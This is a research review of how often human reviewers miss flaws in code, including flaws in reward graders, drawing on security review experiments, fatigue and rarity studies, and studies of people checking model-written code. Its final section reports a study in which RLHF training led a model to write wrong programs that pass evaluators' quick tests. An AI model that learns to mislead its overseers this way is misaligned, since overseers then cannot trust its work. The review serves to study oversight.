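These percentages are shares of everyone who saw that version. Of the reviewers who missed the SQL injection at first, 46% found it on the second attempt, compared with 13% for the negative-number flaw. In the paper's text, the detection rates for the negative-number flaw are 18% in the first review and 40% overall, but the counts in its tables work out to 21% and 32%.

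### Not looking and not knowing

The second attempt helps show why a reviewer missed the flaw. Reviewers who find it after a warning knew enough to recognize it but hadn't been looking for that kind of problem. Those who still miss it may lack the knowledge, or may not think of the situation in which the code does harm.

Nearly half of the people who first missed the SQL injection had not been looking for it. In their own explanations, most said they had needed a reminder to think about security, and one wrote of having looked "mainly for good programming practices" the first time. Those who missed it twice most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

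Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why reviewers missed the negative-number flaw. Nobody needs security training to see that a negative quantity times a price gives a negative bill. Yet 45 people missed the flaw even after they were told that the code had a vulnerability and could read it again. When they explained why, they mentioned inattention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times, and missing knowledge or experience only six times. Another eight mentions came from people who had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They had found a real fault that seemed to fit the warning, so they had little reason to keep searching. A reviewer who knows that a grader is faulty could make the same mistake after finding one harmless error in it.

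The split between not looking and not knowing is rougher than it appears in the table. Reviewers got a second reading, questions about security and an explicit warning all at once, and no comparison group reread the code without the warning. Some who succeeded on the second attempt had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident enough to report it. Some who failed twice may not have tried hard the second time, since the only payment was a five-dollar donation to charity. All of them explained their misses after the researchers had shown them the answer, when it is easy to believe that a little more attention would have been enough.

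In the first review, people who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code found more of them, as did people who had reviewed code more often in the past year. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, which fits what Edmundson and colleagues found.

A manager can't give this warning routinely. Most graders in a collection are presumably sound, and reviewers who are told before every file that it contains a flaw will soon stop believing it. A second experiment tested an instruction that says only what kind of problem to look for, which a manager could truthfully give with every file.

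### Asking for a security review and adding a checklist

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people the same 160-line Java change, which let users register for a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities. About two-thirds of the participants reviewed code daily. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file, where anyone with access could read them. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now defeat quickly. Two security engineers had reviewed the code beforehand without being told what flaws it contained, and each found both.

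The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They asked one group simply to review the code. They told the second that they were interested in security issues and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instructions and a checklist. One checklist had 22 general questions, and the other had only the seven of those that applied to this code. Each checklist covered both planted flaws.

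| What reviewers received | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper also gives overall detection rates of 37% for the password and 53% for MD5, and a reader could easily take these for typical recognition rates. They pool all four groups, and 117 of the 150 people in them had been asked to look for security problems. The rates for an ordinary review are those in the top row, 3% and 21%. With only 33 people in that group, the 3% is imprecise, and a true rate as high as 16% would be compatible with it. (For MD5 in the last row, the paper prints 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

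The headline finding is that people given a security instruction were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this is again a ratio of odds. Eight of the 33 people given an ordinary request (24%) found at least one of the two flaws, compared with 84 of the 117 given a security instruction (72%). The instruction therefore tripled the detection rate.

Tripling the rate is still a large effect for a sentence or two of instruction, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence from the 2021 warning. Reviewers were randomly assigned to receive the instruction, and everyone reviewed the code once, so a second reading can't explain the difference. The instruction also didn't reveal that the code contained a flaw. If a team inspects 10% of its items, raising *r* from 0.21 to 0.61 raises the effective detection probability from 2.1% to 6.1%. To get the same improvement by reading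 more, the team would have to inspect 29% of the items.

The experiment scored only whether people found the planted flaws, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the instruction caused. If asking for security problems makes people more willing to report anything suspicious, false alarms will rise along with true finds. In the experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, reviewers who found more real flaws also reported more false alarms. An increase in false alarms would make the instruction less useful to a team that doesn't have time to check the extra reports.

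The checklists had no detectable benefit. The detection rate for the password in the log was 46% with the short checklist, with the long one and with none. However, the groups were small enough that a real improvement of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed, so the experiment rules out only a very large benefit. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful. Some of them said they had gone back to a line they had passed over because of a question on the checklist, while others had already found the flaw.

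The participants' explanations suggest why a checklist question may not be enough. Among people with a checklist who missed the MD5 flaw, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge, and one had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A question about weak password protection would lead such a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer would still answer it incorrectly. Checklists had a similar weakness in the older inspection experiments.

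Knowing about a particular past incident may help more than general knowledge. The one person who found the logged password after an ordinary request worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of leak. Nine of the explanations from people in that group who missed it mentioned focusing on things other than security. For MD5, three people in the group said that finding such a problem wasn't their job, and one of them assumed that someone else would assess security separately. Reviewers of an environment may similarly assume that another team has already tested its grader.

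### Reviews that missed flaws at Chromium OS

In all three experiments, reviewers read short, unfamiliar programs and faced no consequences for missing a flaw. Reviewers on a real project know the code and may have to deal with the problems caused by flaws they miss. Records from real projects show which flaws got past such reviewers, but because some flaws remain undiscovered, we again can't calculate the true share that reviewers catch.

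In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires review of every change. They used a case-control design, which in medicine compares the histories of people with and without a disease. They compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that introduced one.

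The sample's 42% share of misses (374 of 890) depends on how the researchers collected the cases, so it isn't a miss rate. They found the catches by searching the comments on more than 400,000 reviews for 105 keywords, such as "overflow", and then reading the candidates. They found the misses by tracing 239 security defects that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. A longer keyword list would have added catches, and a few more years of bug reports would have added misses. Either would have changed the 42%, even if people had reviewed equally well.

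Detection rates varied widely by type of flaw. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource, such as memory, after use. But they missed 72 of 81 failures to validate input, 58 of 66 faults in access control, and 62 of 65 cases where the program used a resource after releasing it. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws that are visible in a few lines and to miss those that require running the program or understanding a large part of it.

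The way the researchers collected the reviews probably exaggerates these contrasts. Their search terms included several dangerous functions, so comments about those functions were easy to find. A dangerous call that nobody noticed may also never have led to a security report, and would then be missing from the list of escapes. But the pattern agrees with the 2021 experiment, where most people overlooked an unchecked number whose effect they had to imagine.

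In a statistical model of the same reviews, reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw when a change touched many directories. The odds of catching one were 4.55 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix, possibly because the label made people more careful. Reviewers did better with files they had often reviewed before. General experience again did not help, and those who had done more reviews overall did worse. The researchers suggest haste, fatigue or the lack of a specialised skill as possible reasons.

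### Why files with more reviewers had more vulnerabilities

Braz and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that Edmundson and colleagues thought manual review could be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability. According to the formula for several reviewers, adding people would clearly help if they worked independently. At Chromium OS, however, the number of reviewers was not significantly related to whether they caught the flaw.

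Meneely and colleagues examined about 159,000 code reviews at Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. They counted a source file as vulnerable if developers later fixed a publicly recorded vulnerability in it. Vulnerable files had gone through more reviews, by more people, than other files. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for file size. Thompson mentions bystander apathy as one possible explanation: each reviewer in a large group relies on the others to read carefully.

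That may happen, but the study doesn't show that adding reviewers creates vulnerabilities or makes people miss them, because nobody assigned reviewers to files at random. Developers presumably ask more people to look at code that is complicated or exposed to attackers, and such code would have more vulnerabilities however many people read it. Files that change often also collect more reviewers over the years, and each change can introduce a flaw. Outside researchers may also search important files harder after release and so find more of their vulnerabilities.

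A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a project has 100 risky files and 900 ordinary ones, and many reviewers look at 80 of the risky files but only 90 of the ordinary ones. Suppose too that having many reviewers lowers the share of vulnerable files from 20% to 15% among the risky ones, and from 2% to 1% among the ordinary ones. About 13 of the 170 files with many reviewers are then vulnerable (7.6%), compared with about 20 of the 830 files with few reviewers (2.4%). The heavily reviewed files are about three times as likely to be vulnerable, although the extra reviewers reduced the risk in both kinds of file.

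Meneely and colleagues also found that a file was less likely to be vulnerable if its reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes. These reviewers weren't assigned at random either, so the same caution applies. But experienced security reviewers are unlikely to have been sent mostly to the safest files, so confounding between risk and attention probably weakens this association rather than producing it. The finding is also consistent with the case of the bank employee, who had seen warnings about the same kind of leak.

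Thompson compared whole projects instead of files, using 2,881 repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. There were too many bug reports to read, so he trained a model to estimate how many concerned security. Projects that merged fewer unreviewed changes tended to have fewer security bugs. Projects with more review comments per change had fewer reported issues overall, but no fewer security bugs. This may mean that having someone look at each change helps, while longer discussion does little for security if it is about something else. However, bug reports are an uncertain measure because popular projects attract more people who look for flaws and report them.

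Reviewers seem to rarely discuss security. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of Chromium in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers are surely right not to mention security in some cases, because most changes carry no security risk. But in the 2022 experiment, everyone read code with two vulnerabilities, and three-quarters of those given an ordinary request reported neither.

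### Flaws that need an attack in mind

Unprompted recognition rates in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues ranged from 3% to 65%. The participants had similar backgrounds and read programs of similar length, so differences between the flaws probably explain most of that range. The flaw with a well-known attack had the highest rate. Someone who has learned that attack can recognize the dangerous line by how it looks, without working out what an attacker would do.

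Many grader flaws have no such shape. To spot the flaw in the low-coverage `median` grader, a reviewer has to imagine a function that mishandles lists of even length, much as spotting the negative-number flaw requires imagining an employee who orders minus five days. The 21% for that flaw is therefore a better starting estimate for such a grader than the 65% for SQL injection, although neither experiment used reward code.

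The instruction that worked in 2022 named and defined a kind of problem. For reward code, a comparable instruction might ask reviewers to describe a wrong solution that would still earn full reward. This is more specific than asking them to check the grader for mistakes, and it directs their attention to what the tests don't cover. These experiments didn't test it, and a reviewer who can't think of a wrong solution may conclude that none exists.

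## Fatigue, workload and rare flaws

In most experiments so far, people read a few short programs, each containing a flaw. Reviewers of reward code may read many files in a week, most of them presumably sound. Under those conditions, good reviewers can miss flaws they would otherwise recognize because their attention fades during a long session, they have too much to read in the time available, or flaws are so rare that they stop expecting any. Researchers have measured the effects of workload in code review itself, but most of the evidence on fading attention comes from people monitoring displays, and most of the evidence on rare flaws comes from people searching images.

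### Reading speed and the share of defects found

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, in which they log their time and defects and review their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after accounting for differences in ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews.

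*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation where the gap was much wider. Developers there reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspecting code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't explain the whole difference, because the slower readers were also different people using a different procedure. Kemerer and Paulk compared reviews of the same kind, so their study is better evidence that speed itself matters.

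### Where the usual limits come from

Reviewers are often told to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. All three limits appear in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at the network equipment maker Cisco, completed in 2006. Smart Bear Software, the vendor of the review tool Cisco was using, did the analysis.

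The study's measure is a bigger problem than its origin. Smart Bear judged reviews by the number of defects reported per thousand lines, without knowing how many defects the code contained. This rate can fall as changes get larger even if reviewers never tire. AgileConnection says reviewers typically find about 15 defects an hour. An hour of review at that pace yields 75 defects per thousand lines on a 200-line change, but only 15 per thousand on a 1,000-line change. Conley, who discussed the full study on his website, was troubled by the steady hourly rate because he expected it to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

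Smart Bear derived the one-hour limit from its other two limits, without measuring it, because reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. Its article adds that performance is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort, but cites no study. The developers at Cisco don't seem to have kept to the 400-line limit. The article's totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, though a few very large changes could account for that.

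Advice on reading speed is older than the Cisco study. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred inspections and later testing to relate effort per thousand lines to effectiveness. Engineers could use that model to set recommended speeds. NASA based its limits, including a two-hour maximum for meetings, on inspection data from the early 1990s.

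Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, checked NASA's limits against records from its projects. Inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages an hour found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. But that advantage came from inspections before 1995. In later ones, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

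The two-hour limit on meetings did worse. The 36 inspections with meetings over two hours averaged 23.6 defects, and the 644 with shorter meetings averaged 7.1. Longer meetings also found more defects per page, though fewer per hour of effort. This doesn't prove that long meetings help reviewers, because a team that keeps finding defects has a reason to keep going. Some of the long meetings may also have been several short ones recorded together. Shull and Seaman had already discarded meeting lengths above four hours for that reason. Still, their data don't support the idea that inspections become less effective after two hours.

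### Large changes and working memory

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, nearly all professional developers, to review one small code change and two roughly ten times as large. They took the changes from an open-source program and added defects to them. On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

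Harder defects in the large changes could explain that gap, so the researchers also compared defects of a single type, two swapped arguments in a method call. Reviewers found the one in the small change 76% of the time. When the first large change they saw was the one with two such defects, they found each less than half as often (36% and 32% of the time).

Reviewers also read the large changes faster. They spent about eight and a half minutes on the small change and 30 minutes on the first large one, which had ten times as much code. The experiment therefore can't separate the difficulty of keeping a large change in mind from the effects of reading faster or deciding to put in less effort. The cause makes little difference to a manager who sets a fixed time for each review.

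Baum and colleagues also tested *working memory*, the short-term storage people use while they process information, by having 45 people memorize letters and do arithmetic between them. Those with higher scores tended to find more *delocalized defects*, which reviewers can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The correlation was modest, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For all other defects it was almost exactly zero. Time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor than working memory, even for delocalized defects.

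A low-coverage grader resembles a delocalized defect, because a reviewer can see the gap only by comparing the tests with the prompt. That comparison is presumably harder when the prompt is long and the test suite is spread over several files. An obvious remedy is to show each requirement beside the tests that cover it, which fits the researchers' principle that related parts of a change belong close together. However, their test of better orderings was inconclusive. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

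### The last file in the list

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. In a talk on code review, Bacchelli (2022) cited an earlier study in which reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of the reviews. If reviewers give less attention to later files, a file's name can affect whether they find its flaws.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position in a code review affects whether reviewers find its defects. They gave 106 participants a change to five Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half of the participants. One defect was a corner case where customers at membership level 2 didn't get the discount promised in the documentation. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program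 continue into the next case and apply a second shipping charge.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing `break` was small enough to be chance. For the corner case, the paper reports 64% lower odds of detection in the last position, a drop of about 41% in the detection rate. Each file had only 44 to 63 lines, so the whole review was well within the vendor's size limit. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most still believed that position had not affected whether they found the defects.

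The corner case resembles a grader flaw more than the missing `break` does, because a reviewer has to compare the documentation with the code and notice a value that the code leaves out. One experiment with one defect of each kind can't establish that a late position reduces detection more for such flaws, but it gives a reason to vary the order in which people review graders. If two reviewers work independently at this experiment's corner-case rates, and the flawed file comes last for both, there is a 59% chance that at least one finds the flaw. If one of them reads the list backwards, the chance is 75%. It would be 85% if the file came first for both, but that can't be arranged for every file.

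The effect is harder to see in real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 sets of proposed changes from 182 GitHub projects and checked whether the files were later involved in bug fixes. The share of files that were rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. A measure that counts more than half of all files as buggy probably includes many bugs that no reviewer could have caught, which would make any effect of position harder to detect. File order was also not random, so files in different positions differed in content.

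The pattern was clearer for comments. Rahman and colleagues estimate that each extra file in a change lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. In their model, the odds for a file in a 12-file change are about 40% of those for a file in a two-file change. But files that later needed bug fixes had received slightly more comments than the others. Reviewers may have sensed that those files were risky without finding what was wrong.

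### More code than reviewers can read

AI agents can write code faster than people can read it, so the flaws reviewers miss by reading quickly matter more as teams use these agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over inspection from people, partly because human reviewers were never good at finding deep defects. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there mostly spread knowledge and made code easier to maintain. That argument concerns how people review under ordinary conditions. For now, the best estimates of how much their recognition rate falls when AI-written changes pile up have to come from the older data on speed.

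When the hours for review are fixed, reading faster raises the sampling probability *s* and lowers the recognition rate *r*. Let reviewers have *H* hours for a collection of *L* lines, and let them read *v* lines an hour, with *r*(*v*) as their recognition rate at that speed. As long as they can't finish the collection,

P(caught) = (v × H / L) × r(v)

Reading faster catches more flaws only while v × r(v), the reading speed times the share of flaws recognized at that speed, rises. Suppose a team has just enough hours to read every grader at 200 lines an hour, and recognizes 68% of flaws at that speed. Agents then help it write 3.5 times as much reward code, while its review hours stay the same. If the reviewers keep their pace, they read 29% of the code and catch about 19% of the flaws. If they speed up to 700 lines an hour and their recognition rate falls to 14%, they read all the code and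 catch 14% of the flaws.

The two recognition rates come from the organisation whose slow and fast reviews were different activities, so the example probably exaggerates how many more flaws reviewers miss when they work faster. It still shows that coverage can be misleading, because the team that skims can report that people reviewed every grader, yet it catches fewer flaws than the team that left 71% unread.

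A reviewer who already recognizes 68% of flaws can't double that rate by reading at half the speed, so they would catch fewer flaws in the same amount of time. Slower reading might still be worthwhile for a grader used in thousands of rollouts, or if it reveals a kind of flaw that fast readers never see.

### Attention during a long session

Psychologists study sustained attention with vigilance tasks. Typically, a person watches a display for a long time and reports brief, infrequent signals, such as a pointer moving further than usual. As the watch continues, people miss more signals or respond more slowly. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*.

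*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly, whereas a radiologist's image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. Code also stays in view, so a reviewer who loses concentration for a few seconds can reread the line, while someone monitoring a display may lose the signal for good. Miss rates from display monitoring therefore can't substitute for the miss rates of code reviewers. They might be a better guide for someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past as it works.

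The experiment by Baum and colleagues gives some direct evidence, because each participant reviewed two large changes in a row. From the first review to the second, the average time fell from 30 minutes to 21, and the average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. On those averages, reviewers found slightly more defects per hour in the second review, so they seem to have stopped sooner rather than become worse at seeing defects.

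The swapped arguments fit this reading. Participants who saw that large change second found the two defects 40% and 32% of the time, almost the same as the 36% and 32% among those who saw it first. But the median participant spent only 84 minutes on all three reviews, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people review in the fourth hour of a working day. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews, and they may have been the most tired.

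Reviewers in the file-order experiment also spent less time on later files. If tired reviewers miss flaws mostly because they stop early, a team could detect this by recording the time spent on each file, without knowing which files are flawed. These records would not identify a reviewer who spends the full ten minutes on the last file without paying attention.

### Flaws that reviewers have stopped expecting

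In a visual search experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each one contains a target, such as a particular letter among other letters. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the *low-prevalence effect*.

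Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which radiologists and airport security officers also missed targets more often when they were rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures shouldn't be attributed to rarity alone, because a faint tumour or a well-hidden weapon would be hard to see at any frequency.

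Part of the effect may come from a change in how much evidence people want before they report something. *Signal detection theory* separates that threshold from the ability to tell targets from everything else. Suppose a reviewer gives each grader a suspicion score. Sound graders average 0 and flawed ones average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer reports every grader that scores above a threshold. The last two columns of the table give the expected total of misses and false alarms in a batch of 1,000 graders.

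| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarms among sound graders | Mistakes if 500 are flawed | Mistakes if 10 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 159 | 159 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 261 | 28 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% | 421 | 10 |

If half of the graders are flawed, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 1. If only ten are flawed, the best threshold rises to 3, and the reviewer misses 84% of the flaws. The reviewer is equally good at telling flawed graders from sound ones in both cases. But when only ten are flawed, a threshold of 1 catches about eight of them and raises about 157 false alarms, while reporting nothing would produce only ten mistakes.

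The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed flaw does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, a threshold of 1 is again the best of the three, even with ten flawed graders in 1,000. Reviewers are unlikely to calculate this, and their colleagues can push them toward a worse threshold by complaining about false alarms when nobody hears about the misses.

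Such a threshold would explain why some reviewers in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues noticed the SQL injection but didn't report it at first. A team could recover some such flaws by asking reviewers to write down weaker suspicions too and rate how sure they are of each, but someone would then have to check the extra reports.

A lower threshold can't help with a flaw the reviewer never looked at. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most misses of rare targets in laboratory searches happen because people give up before looking at the target. On this account, people learn to end the search sooner when they seldom find anything. Incomplete searches also seem to account for more than a third of the cases in which radiologists miss a cancer.

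In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention rather than to quitting the search early. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images, and recorded how often their minds wandered. If they are right, rarity and fading attention are more closely linked than they look, since people who rarely find anything may also find it harder to concentrate. The disagreement matters for remedies because someone who quits early needs a reason to continue, but making a distracted person search for longer may only prolong the distraction.

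In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock studied rare attacks in a setting closer to software security. Their participants handled 300 messages in a simulated office email system, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person in that group faced only about three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that an automatic filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the ones that remain.

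Reading email is more like reading code than searching for letters is, but applying the email results to code review is still an extrapolation, because the main code review experiments included no programs without flaws. Flaws are also not rare in every collection. If a fifth of the graders have low-coverage tests, as in the weaker of Rajan's two attacks on benchmark tasks, reviewers who look for such tests will keep finding them. The effect of rarity should become stronger once a team has repaired the common flaws.

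Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one raised detection of rare targets: inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether their answers were right. People then found more of the rare targets in the remaining images, but they also raised more false alarms, as they would if they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. An experiment that showed people where they had looked also found no benefit.

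Incentives look somewhat more promising. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. For reward code, the nearest equivalent of the bursts is to plant flaws among the graders and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. A team that tries this should count false alarms as well as the flaws reviewers find.

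## People checking code written by language models

In the experiments discussed so far, reviewers mostly read code written by people. Reviewers of training environments also read a lot of code written by language models, both in agent rollouts and in graders that engineers built with a coding assistant. The main experiments on how well people check such code date from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so these experiments are better evidence about how people review code than about the code current models write.

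### OpenAI's experiment with planted bugs

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which contractors rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards answers with high predicted ratings. If the contractors overlook bugs, training can reward buggy code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested whether CriticGPT, a model built on GPT-4 to write criticism of code, could help.

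Contractors first edited answers from ChatGPT to add subtle bugs. For each bug, they wrote the comment a good code reviewer would have made, which defined in advance what counted as catching it. They also tested the bugs on a model critic. McAleese and colleagues asked them to use bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but didn't enforce this strictly. The paper calls this editing "tampering", but the contractors changed only the answers, not a grader.

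Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the edited code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per item. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline items, which they did 4% of the time. Another contractor, who knew about the planted bug but not who had written the review, judged whether the review pointed out the bug.

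The human reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training in criticism. McAleese and colleagues show the human catch rate as a bar in a chart but print no number for it, so the experiment doesn't provide a miss rate that developers could reuse.

Haste is an unlikely explanation. In the training data, which came from the same source, answers with a planted bug averaged about 400 tokens (word fragments). That is perhaps 40 lines of Python. Fifty minutes for 40 lines is about a quarter of the recommended maximum of 200 lines an hour, though that time includes writing the review.

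After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues suggested three reasons for the gap. They thought the most important was that contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. The second was that contractors lacked some knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the third was that some bugs were hard to see. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, and they ran no experiment to separate the causes. If they are right about the first reason, contractors may have suspected some of the bugs they missed but not written them down.

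The comparison also favoured long lists of complaints, because every item contained a planted bug and a long list had a good chance of including it. The code was short, and reviewers never had to search a repository or follow a bug across files. The contractors were people OpenAI paid to produce training data, and McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models of the time. An engineer who knows an environment well might do better than these contractors on its grader, though the grader would probably be longer and spread over more files.

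### Planted bugs and bugs that people had already noticed

McAleese and colleagues ran a second comparison on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. They used answers that a contractor had rated low while pointing out a clear problem. People did better on these bugs than on the planted ones, and the bugs were less severe on average. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% for code with planted bugs.

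The natural bugs are more realistic, but somebody had already recognized every one of them, so they have the same bias as any set of known flaws. With the earlier mixture of easy flaws (*r* = 0.9) and hard ones (*r* = 0.1), a first reviewer finds 45 easy flaws and 5 hard ones out of 100. An equally able second reviewer, tested only on those 50, finds 41 of them, or 82%, although the true average across all 100 is 50%.

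On the other hand, people would probably miss fewer of the ordinary bugs in ChatGPT's code than of the planted ones, because contractors chose the planted bugs to be difficult. This doesn't explain why people did worse than the models, since the contractors chose bugs that were difficult for a model, which should have lowered the models' scores at least as much as the human ones.

### The cost in invented problems

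CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught more bugs than people did, but they also described bugs that didn't exist and raised trivial complaints much more often. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews raised fewer of these false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors.

Models that invented more problems also caught more real ones, and so did reviews that made more claims. To adjust the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate reviews for each answer and picked the one with the highest total of predicted rating and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer reviews that reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. A team that uses a model to screen graders faces the same choice, and the best setting depends on how many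 false reports its people have time to check.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for the general public, reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This means that another contractor, shown both reviews, preferred the assisted one about 60% of the time, not that assisted reviewers caught 60% of bugs or 60% more bugs. OpenAI also acknowledges that contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

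### A second look at answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also rechecked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. CriticGPT reviewed a large number of these answers, and when it reported a problem, a person reexamined the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who looked at flawless-rated answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

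The two percentages don't establish that the critique quadrupled the number of errors people found, because they cover different sets of answers. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that the second raters found alone. If it flagged nearly all of them, the critiques revealed about four times as many problems. Some of the people who read a critique may also have believed a false one, since only the raters' own judgments determined which answers counted as bad.

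When CriticGPT flagged an answer that a person had passed, a second person agreed with the flag about one time in four, so rereading flagged answers is an easy way to find some of the flaws a reviewer missed. Later audits have used coding agents to check benchmarks in a similar way.

### Wrong programs that pass a quick check

The OpenAI experiment tested people on bugs that other people had planted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training itself favours mistakes that people overlook. Their programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and they counted a program as correct if it passed them all.

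Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. No student saw the same problem twice, and they didn't know whether the model had written a program before or after training.

In a pilot study, students typically checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem as a substitute for human approval. The correlation between this substitute and the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. Low-coverage tests like this also appear in reward code.

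| Students' verdicts on programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted as correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share that were correct barely rose. Students then accepted almost half of the wrong programs. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one.

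Students could also avoid a miss more easily here than in most code review, because they only had to doubt the program. They would have scored lower if they'd had to identify the flaw. But nine minutes is very little time for a contest problem. The sample was also small, and although nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, the increase only just reached statistical significance.

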